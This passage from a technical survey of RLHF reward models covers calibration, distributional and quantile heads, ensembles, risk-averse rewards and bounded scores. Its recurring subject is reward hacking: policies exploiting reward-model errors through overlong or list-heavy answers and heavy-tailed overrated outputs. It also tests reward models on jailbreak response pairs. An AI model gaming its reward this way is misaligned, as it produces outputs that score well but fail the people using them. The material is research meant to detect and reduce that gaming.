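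Anthropic saw calibration worsen in real training. Its reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons of responses from its early assistant, but 67% accurate on responses from models trained with RLHF. Some loss of accuracy is natural because better responses are harder to tell apart, and it need not harm calibration. But crowdworkers' preferences between successive versions of the policy also did not match the reward model's predictions. Anthropic then collected comparisons from newer policies about once a week and retrained the reward model on them. With dataset size held constant, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained using a data mixture that included these newer comparisons.

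Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration throughout a training run. They used the decision model's probabilities as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B. They kept its two Platt constants fixed at values they had fitted to answers from four older language models. Over 100 steps and 25,600 maths answers, the decision model's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge in a matching run. Its average prediction stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit its errors.

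Calibration was worse on hard problems. In another run, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed before. The decision model's average prediction was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and the ECE rose to 0.11. This was probably because the Platt constants had been fitted on problems of mixed difficulty, where correct answers were more common. Refitting the constants with new labels can help in such cases. On Python programming problems, doing this with 100 labelled answers lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

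Neither run used a scalar reward model, so it is unknown whether a Platt-scaled one would have stayed calibrated for as long. It is also unclear how much the better calibration helped the policy. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the decision model and to 75.5% with the ordinary judge, but with one run each, that difference could be noise (p = 0.16). The training setup may have limited the benefit of calibration. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the answers to each prompt, which cancels any error those answers share. The policy also got all eight answers right or all eight wrong on 57% of prompts, so on those prompts there was no correct answer to favour over an incorrect one.

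## What the width of a predicted distribution says about uncertainty

A categorical head predicts a distribution for every score, but the distribution's width is an ambiguous sign of the score's reliability because it can have several causes. Raters may disagree, the outcome may be random, the designers may have smoothed the training target, or the model may have seen too little data. Cross-entropy training makes the width reflect disagreement, randomness and smoothing, but does very little to make it reflect a lack of data.

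### What cross-entropy teaches a head about spread

Suppose 60% of raters give a response 5 and 40% give it 2, and each rating is a separate training example. If $\bar{q}$ is the average of their targets, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = -\sum_i \bar{q}_i \log p_i = H(\bar{q}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\bar{q} \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(\bar{q})$ doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only when $p$ equals $\bar{q}$. With one-hot targets, the best output is therefore 0.6 on bin 5 and 0.4 on bin 2, and its width reflects real disagreement.

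The width of a critic's predicted distribution comes from randomness in the outcome. If a half-finished solution succeeds with probability $p$ and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$, so a 30% chance of success gives a standard deviation of 0.46. The mean alone determines this variance, so the width of a perfect critic's distribution adds no information when rewards are binary. HL-Gauss adds width through smoothing. With a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 0.15, even a solution certain to succeed would get a distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

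The loss can also distort the width, as OPRM's loss does by penalizing ties. And if the network can't distinguish two kinds of response, it predicts for both a distribution wide enough to cover the labels of each.

The formula does not depend on how much data the model has seen. The best prediction is the same for ten ratings split 6 to 4 as for 10,000 split 6,000 to 4,000. For text unlike anything in the training data, the loss sets no target, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

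That extrapolation can easily produce a narrow distribution. The five-bin head described earlier gave bin 4 a probability of 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.89 for the whole distribution. Logits are weighted sums of the network's features, so strange text that activates the same features more strongly makes the logits more extreme. Tripling the logits raises bin 4's probability to 0.94 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.26, although there is no more evidence than before. Many language models normalize the size of their final features, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out, because the mix of features can still change.

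### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, want the width to measure disagreement. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

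They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. For example, suppose response A is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats C 90% of the time and A 40% of the time, so its average is 65%. The model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B and A's mean value is 6 against B's 2.8.

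No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the mean values. If A is worth 0 to everyone and B is worth 3 to half of raters and −1 to the other half, raters split evenly and B has the higher mean. If B is instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, raters still split evenly, but B has the lower mean. They would also split evenly if B were worth 30 and −10, so comparisons don't determine the width of B's distribution either, unless the method makes further assumptions.

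Distributional preference learning makes such assumptions and predicts a distribution of values for each response. Its mean-and-variance version has two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and assumes a normal distribution. If a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

If a model predicts a mean score of 1.3 for response A and 0.4 for response B, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 90%. Raising A's standard deviation to 2 lowers that chance to 67%. When raters disagree about a certain kind of response, the model can therefore reduce its loss by widening the distribution. But multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the predicted chances unchanged, so a width is meaningful only in comparison with the same model's other outputs.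 The formula also treats the two scores as independent, though the same rater judged both responses. If some raters are more generous than others, that can't be detected from their comparisons.

The categorical version has ten bins between 0 and 1. Like OPRM, it compares two responses by the probability that a draw from one's distribution is higher than a draw from the other's, but it counts a tie as half a win. The researchers added a small entropy bonus to stabilize training, so part of the distribution's width comes from that bonus.

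To detect hidden context across a whole dataset, they compare the variation between responses with the average width:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat{\mu}]}{\operatorname{Var}[\hat{\mu}] + \mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2]}$$

A low value means that much of the predicted variation lies within responses, which suggests missing context. In a toy problem where a hidden coin flip affected the value of some options, the method gave wide distributions only to those options.

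They then tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, where some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. With the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for training on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for both together. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three training sets. The figures can't be compared across versions, because an $r^2$ of 0.53 came from mixed labels in the first and from harmlessness labels alone in the second.

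In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which objective applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness half tried to provoke harmful answers. To get a clear test, the researchers had to strengthen the conflict, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. The experiment shows that the method can detect a strong conflict, but conflicts in ordinary datasets may be weaker.

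### Risk-averse scoring of jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers, and many work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, one safe and one harmful in each pair, and counted how often a model scored the harmful one higher. The risk-averse variants score a response by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution, which is the value that the predicted score has only a 1% chance of falling below.

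| Model | Training labels | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley-Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

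One prompt was a request for a Wikipedia-style article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal, but also a larger variance because it was both helpful and harmful. The 0.01 quantile of a normal distribution is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. If the harmful answer had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, its 0.01 quantile would be −1.33, compared with −0.20 for a refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

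The categorical result is more convincing. With risk aversion, the categorical model preferred the harmful response in 25 of 187 pairs, compared with 47 for Bradley-Terry. The mean-and-variance model did so in 38, an improvement that could partly be chance. Without risk aversion, both models did worse than Bradley-Terry. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these scores, so the experiment shows only that the risk-averse reward models ranked these pairs better.

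They also state that the method doesn't model uncertainty from limited data. A wide distribution here means that raters with different aims would probably disagree. The distribution can be narrow even when the model hasn't seen similar responses.

### Ensembles of scalar reward models

Disagreement within an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty more directly than the width of one model's distribution does. Coste and colleagues combined their five scalar models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

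They first tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules improved the final gold score over single models, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. With flipped labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or penalizing variance did not.

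In PPO training, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it required a KL penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score. Disagreement among the reward models also grew as the policy changed. With flipped labels, the variance rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty.

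The variance also started much higher with flipped labels than with clean ones, so ensemble disagreement reflects label noise as well as ignorance about new text.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when picking the best of 16 new responses, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and chatbot answers. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, so an ensemble whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, like Coste and colleagues', probably understates the uncertainty.

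In one summarization test, the highest-scoring of many samples beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time when scored by a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the comparisons, so it may have shared some errors with the reward models being tested.

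The variance of a scalar ensemble can also reflect differences in the models' zero points. Suppose one Bradley-Terry model scores two responses to a prompt at 5 and 3, and another scores them at 1 and −1. The models agree completely about the comparison, but each response's score has a variance of 4 across the two models. Eisenstein and colleagues address this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

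Even the diverse ensembles missed errors that all their members shared. When chatbots were trained for helpfulness with these ensembles as the reward, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summarization models trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. All the members scored these responses highly, so the variance between their scores did little to reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, and suggest that dropout may fail in the same way. This evidence about categorical heads is indirect, but there is little reason to expect one head to detect an error that five separately pretrained networks miss.

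### Separating disagreement from ignorance

An ensemble of categorical models can separate the two. If model $k$ of $K$ predicts a distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means, the variance of the pooled distribution is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^2$$

The average width inside the models estimates disagreement or randomness, and the variance of their means estimates ignorance.

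Suppose four reward models score a joke, and each assigns probability 0.5 to bin 1 and 0.5 to bin 5. For a legal answer, two of the models put all their probability on bin 1 and the other two put it all on bin 5. Averaging the four distributions gives the same result for both responses, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. The joke's variance is all within the individual models' distributions, since each model predicts that raters are divided. The legal answer's variance comes entirely from disagreement between the models, which more training data would probably reduce. A single head that output the averaged distribution could not distinguish these cases.

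### Quantile heads for reward models

A categorical head fixes the scores and learns their probabilities. A quantile head fixes the probabilities and learns the scores. Its 0.9 output, for example, should be the score that 90% of ratings fall below. The usual training loss is the pinball loss. For a rating $y$ and a predicted quantile $q$ at level $\tau$, it is

$$\rho_\tau(y - q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

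At $\tau = 0.9$, the loss is 0.9 for a prediction one point too low and 0.1 for a prediction one point too high, so training moves the prediction to the point where only a tenth of the ratings are higher.

A quantile head needs no preset range, so it avoids the truncation and resolution problems of fixed bins. But it lacks the guaranteed bounds of a categorical head, and separately trained quantiles can cross, so the predicted 0.9 quantile may be lower than the 0.8 quantile. Quantiles are also an awkward way to describe binary outcomes. If 30% of solutions succeed, every quantile below 0.7 should be 0 and every quantile above it should be 1. Like a categorical head, a quantile head learns the spread of the labels and gets no training signal about unfamiliar text.

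In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) froze an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and trained linear layers on top of it to predict 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety. A second network uses the prompt to set each attribute's weight. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, only slightly above the 90.8 of ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts a single number for each attribute.

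Dorka presents the model's output as a distribution that can have separate peaks for conflicting preferences, but the model can erase those peaks when it combines attributes, because it averages their quantiles at each level. Suppose a response scores 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, both with certainty. With equal weights, every combined quantile is 0.5, so the combined distribution has zero width, indicating complete certainty, even though the two attributes are at opposite extremes.

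Dorka also trained two policies, one on the mean reward and one on a risk-averse utility that penalizes low quantiles. The risk-averse policy's responses had higher low quantiles and a similar mean. But these measurements came from the same reward model used to train both policies, so they don't show that people would have found fewer terrible responses.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a calibration step called conformal prediction in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They hold back 20% of the training data and count how many gaps between neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to cover each rating. For new responses, they use a number of gaps that covers at least 90% of the held-back ratings. The guarantee holds on average, so coverage could be 95% on nine tenths of responses and 45% on the rest. It also applies only to new data from the same source, so it no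 longer holds once the policy writes different kinds of response.

During GRPO training, the method would shrink the advantages of responses with wide intervals. The weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise},i}^2}$$

where the noise variance comes from the interval's width and the signal variance is what remains of the group's reward variance after subtracting the average noise. If the signal variance is 1, a noise variance of 0.25 gives a weight of 0.8 and a noise variance of 9 gives 0.1. The printed formula divides the interval's full width, where it should use half the width, so for normally distributed rewards it overstates the noise variance fourfold.

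Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A bloated answer scores 20, a good one scores 8 and the group average is 9, so GRPO gives the bloated answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. Their method would shrink the bloated answer's advantage, but the good answer's would still be negative because the method keeps the unweighted average of 9 as the baseline.

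The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments don't train a policy. They test how accurately the model predicts ratings on the half of the test data where its intervals are narrowest. On the HelpSteer dataset, the model explained 54.3% of the variance in ratings on that half, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives. Using the median as the point reward is also a problem, because if 60% of raters give a response 5 and 40% give it 1, the reward is 5 although the mean is 3.4.

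### Quantile critics

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic for language models with three heads of 200 quantiles each. It computes an advantage at every quantile and averages the results. Because each step is linear, the average equals the ordinary advantage computed from the critic's mean. The distribution can therefore help the policy only by changing how well the critic learns.

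The width of the distribution that DVPO's critic predicts is partly a product of the training objective, so it isn't a neutral estimate of how much outcomes vary. Besides the usual quantile loss, DVPO has terms that compress the lower tail and stretch the upper one, which are meant to ignore noisy penalties and encourage exploration.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on questions whose reference answers came from majority votes among the model's own attempts, so many rewards were wrong. After training on maths, DVPO averaged 39.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 34.7% for PPO with a scalar critic. After training on science, the figures were 39.6% and 37.3%. Without the tail control, DVPO's average after science training fell to 36.4%, below the scalar critic's. Most of that drop came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small sets of competition problems. These results don't show that predicting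 quantiles is useful in itself.

*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate quantiles with a flow, a network that gradually turns random numbers into plausible returns. A flow can represent complicated distributions without fixed bins or quantile levels. DFPO again reshapes the tails on purpose, so the width of its predicted distribution is hard to interpret for the same reason.

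### Turning a distribution into a cautious reward

A policy needs one number per response, so any use of the width requires a rule for combining it with the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a rule by imagining an adversary who replaces the predicted distribution $p$ with a worse one, $Q$. The adversary tries to lower the average reward but pays a price for moving away from $p$:

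$$\tilde{r}_{\text{cautious}} = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\}$$

To solve this, let $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define the distribution $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the KL divergence between $Q$ and $Q^*$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log C$$

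Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and its minimum is zero, at $Q = Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{cautious}} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

A different starting point gives the opposite attitude to risk. With a known reward and a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward is uncertain, one could average $e^{r/\beta}$ over its distribution. The effective reward is then

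$$\tilde{r}_{\text{seeking}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

The exponential function curves upward, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average reward. The version with plus signs is therefore at or above the mean, and the version with minus signs is at or below it. They equal the mean only when the distribution has no spread. For a normal distribution, they are exactly $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ and $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

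Take the two five-bin distributions from earlier that share an expected score of 3.68. The one mostly near bin 4 has a variance of 0.79, and the one split between bins 1 and 5 has a variance of 3.54. The formulas treat them very differently:

| Effective reward | Mostly near bin 4 | Split between bins 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Cautious, β = 10 | 3.64 | 3.50 |
| Cautious, β = 1 | 3.17 | 2.07 |
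| Cautious, β = 0.1 | 1.36 | 1.11 |
| Risk-seeking, β = 1 | 3.99 | 4.61 |
| Mean minus variance/2β, β = 1 | 3.29 | 1.91 |
| Mean minus variance/2β, β = 0.1 | −0.26 | −14.01 |

With β = 1, the cautious rule gives the narrower distribution a much higher reward than the split one, while the risk-seeking rule gives the split one the higher reward. Both rewards approach the mean as β grows. As β shrinks, the cautious reward approaches the lowest score that has any probability. For an ensemble of scalar models, this is the lowest member's score, which is one of Coste and colleagues' rules. A softmax head always gives every bin some probability, so the cautious reward approaches 1 for every response and can't distinguish between responses. The variance penalty also fails when β is small, but by giving rewards far below the bottom of the scale.

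Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, with β set to the KL coefficient so that $\lambda = 1/2\beta$. They acknowledge that the penalty on the adversary and the KL penalty on the policy are separate quantities, and that they equate them for simplicity. This can make $\lambda$ very large. A KL coefficient of 0.01 gives $\lambda = 50$, while Coste and colleagues got good PPO results with 0.1. A variance estimated from five models also has a typical error of about 71%, which a large $\lambda$ would magnify. The paper reports no experiments, so it is useful for showing how the existing rules are related rather than for its recommended setting.

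The formula's penalty also doesn't depend on why a distribution is wide. When the width comes from rater disagreement, the penalty steers the policy away from responses that divide raters, which may be right for dangerous advice and wrong for jokes. The formula offers almost no protection when the head is wrong but its distribution is narrow. If a head wrongly gives a strange response probability 0.98 on bin 5 and 0.02 on bin 4, the cautious reward with β = 1 is 4.97, compared with a mean of 4.98.

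With several categorical models, a developer could apply the formula only to the models' expected scores. The joke that divides raters would keep its reward of 3, because all four models predict that mean. The legal answer's reward would drop to 1.67, because its expected scores are 1, 1, 5 and 5. But this method works only when the models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all gave higher rewards to answers written as lists, so the formula would have barely reduced those answers' rewards.

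## Whether a bounded score range limits overoptimization

The top bin of a categorical head caps every score, which might reduce overoptimization by limiting the reward for extreme responses. The cap applies even to errors that an ensemble can't detect because all its members share them, such as overrating lists. But a model with bins from 1 to 5 can still give a bad response 4.9 and a good one 4.5, and some training algorithms magnify such small differences.

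### The gold-model experiment

Much of what researchers know about how overoptimization progresses comes from Gao and colleagues, who used a gold reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion, all with scalar heads. In the main experiment, they trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons, always labelling the response that the gold model scored higher as the preferred one.

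The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. The gold score typically rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

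The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the initial gain and the eventual decline, and each method has its own values. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ and returns to zero at $d = 4$. Since best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, the peak occurs at about 150 responses per prompt.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They also found that larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and that a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

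The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one after repeating the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scalar proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

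$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The experiments varied the amount of data, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that score and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Returns diminish quickly under either form. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, the 500-fold increase in data from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

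Their theoretical upper bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, so a better output head could only bring the policy closer to the bound or soften the decline after the peak. However, the proof treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, whereas real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes the strongest theoretical case for a bounded reward. It writes the modelled reward as true quality plus an error and examines whether a KL penalty can control the error. That depends on how rare large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

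When rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward by occasionally giving a vastly overrated response. Suppose it does so with probability $10/x$, and each such response earns a reward of at least $x$. The average reward then rises by about 10 or more, whatever $x$ is. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for two kinds of tail.

| Chance of a reward above $x$ before training | KL at $x$ = 1,000 | KL at $x$ = 100,000 |
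|---|---|---|
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0024 |
| $e^{-x}$ (exponential tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the overrated responses rarer and more extreme until the KL divergence is close to zero. Nearly all its other responses stay the same, so their true quality doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

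A bounded reward rules this out. If every reward lies between $a$ and $b$, a standard inequality (Pinsker's) limits the gain in average reward to

$$(b-a)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}}$$

When scores range from 1 to 5, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0024 from its starting point can raise the average score by at most 0.14. The range limit has to apply to each response's score, as it does with a categorical head. Kwa and colleagues warn that compressing the average reward into a bounded range instead would encourage the policy to stay close to its starting point and gain almost no true quality.

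However, they found no clear sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. When they searched for high-scoring token sequences, the best one scored only 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and was extremely improbable. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The models are also small and old, so newer ones could behave differently.

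Heavy tails probably don't explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit. They therefore suspect that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiment depend on quality. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the decline to responses unlike the training data. A bound doesn't correct this kind of error, because a reward model that has learned "longer is better" from short answers can still give higher scores to longer ones on a scale from 1 to 5.

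Bounds can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent: clipping its reward would remove its incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. This matters less for chatbot answers if their usefulness levels off.

### Squashing a scalar score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested bounded rewards in actual training. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), keeps a scalar Bradley-Terry model but passes its score through the logistic function:

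$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\!\left(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the score of the policy's response, and $r_{\text{ref}}^{m}$ are the scores of $M$ responses from the starting model to the same prompt. The reward is the reward model's estimate of how often a rater would prefer the policy's response over one from the starting model.

They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The table gives win rates adjusted for length. The starting model would score 50%.

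| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1% |
| Standardized by the running mean and spread | None | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | Moving | 0.0% |
| Merged weights of five reward models | None | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

A bounded score range is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent collapse. PAR, which is bounded, did best, but the clipped reward is also bounded and failed completely. One likely reason is that its ceiling rises with the mean, so the policy can keep pushing the ceiling up. The merged reward model is unbounded and still avoided collapse.

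Changing the scale of the reward also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. Rescaling a wide range of scores to lie between 0 and 1 shrinks the differences between them, which has much the same effect as raising the KL coefficient. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, so some of the benefit of both bounded rewards could come from a stronger relative penalty.

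The flattening of PAR's rewards near the top of their range probably matters more than the ceiling. With the PAR paper's KL coefficient of 0.005, the ideal policy multiplies the relative odds of two responses by $e^{\Delta r/0.005}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 would still allow a factor of $e^{200}$. For two responses with raw scores 5 and 10 above a single reference, the factor is $e^{1000}$ with raw rewards. PAR gives these responses rewards of 0.9933 and 0.99995, which reduces the factor to 3.8.

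A categorical head with two bins, with values 0 and 1, flattens in the same way because its expected score is the logistic function of the difference between its logits. Unlike PAR, it doesn't subtract a reference score for each prompt, and PAR did much worse without that step. Omitting the subtraction may be less of a problem for a categorical head that has learned quality levels from labels.

PAR mainly prevented decline, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. In further experiments on another dataset, PPO with raw scores went wrong on three of four base models, but not on Qwen3-4B. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama 3.1 8B, the final win rate was near 62% with PAR and 52% with raw scores, while on Qwen3-4B it was about 81% with PAR and 84% without. Fu and colleagues suspect that much of PAR's benefit comes from keeping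 the critic stable, because large rewards produce large squared errors. If so, a categorical critic might give some of the same protection.

### Why scalar models are fragile on new inputs

Extreme scores partly reflect how Bradley-Terry training changes the network. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, split the scalar score, leaving out any constant, into three factors:

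$$r = \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert \cdot \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \cdot \cos\psi$$

The score is the product of the length of the head's weight vector, the length of the hidden vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vector's length stayed near 1 throughout training. The loss falls as the score gap between chosen and rejected responses widens, and training widened this gap by pushing their hidden vectors apart. The lengths of the hidden vectors became more variable and shifted on unfamiliar data, which changes scores even when the vector's direction stays the same.

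To measure the effect on accuracy, Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM as a gold model and compared its rankings with those of newly trained reward models. On new prompts, one Bradley-Terry model had a rank correlation of 0.705 with the gold model. On new prompts with responses from language models absent from the training data, the correlation fell to 0.587.

Their remedy adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of each batch's scores towards zero. It made the hidden vectors' lengths more consistent and improved agreement with the gold model on both familiar and new data. The policy's gold score kept rising throughout training with the penalized reward model, but levelled off in the second half with the ordinary one. In another run, the penalty raised the policy's length-controlled win rate only from 8.4% to 9.0%, but cut the average answer length from 2,180 to 1,337.

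The experiments support the penalty better than they support the explanation of why it works. As printed, the penalty is the square of the batch's average score. It is zero for a batch with scores of +10 and −10, so it doesn't directly discourage extreme scores. The gradient given in the paper is for a different penalty, which squares each score individually.

A categorical head would limit the effect of a long hidden vector but wouldn't remove it. Suppose unfamiliar text triples $\mathbf{h}$ without changing its direction. A scalar score of 1.3 becomes 3.9, ignoring any bias term. The five-bin example's expected score rises from 3.68 to 3.96, and no multiple of its logits could take it above 4, the score of its most likely bin. If the top bin had the largest logit, the score would approach 5 as $\mathbf{h}$ grew.

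### Bounds and best-of-n

Squashing every score into a bounded range with the same increasing function doesn't change which answer best-of-$n$ selects, because the selection depends only on the order of the scores. If a scalar model scores a bad answer at 50 and a good one at 6, applying the logistic function to both scores still leaves the bad answer ranked first.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the expected quality of the winner using only the ranks of the scores. Let $u$ be a response's position among all possible responses to the prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality at that position. Then

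$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du$$

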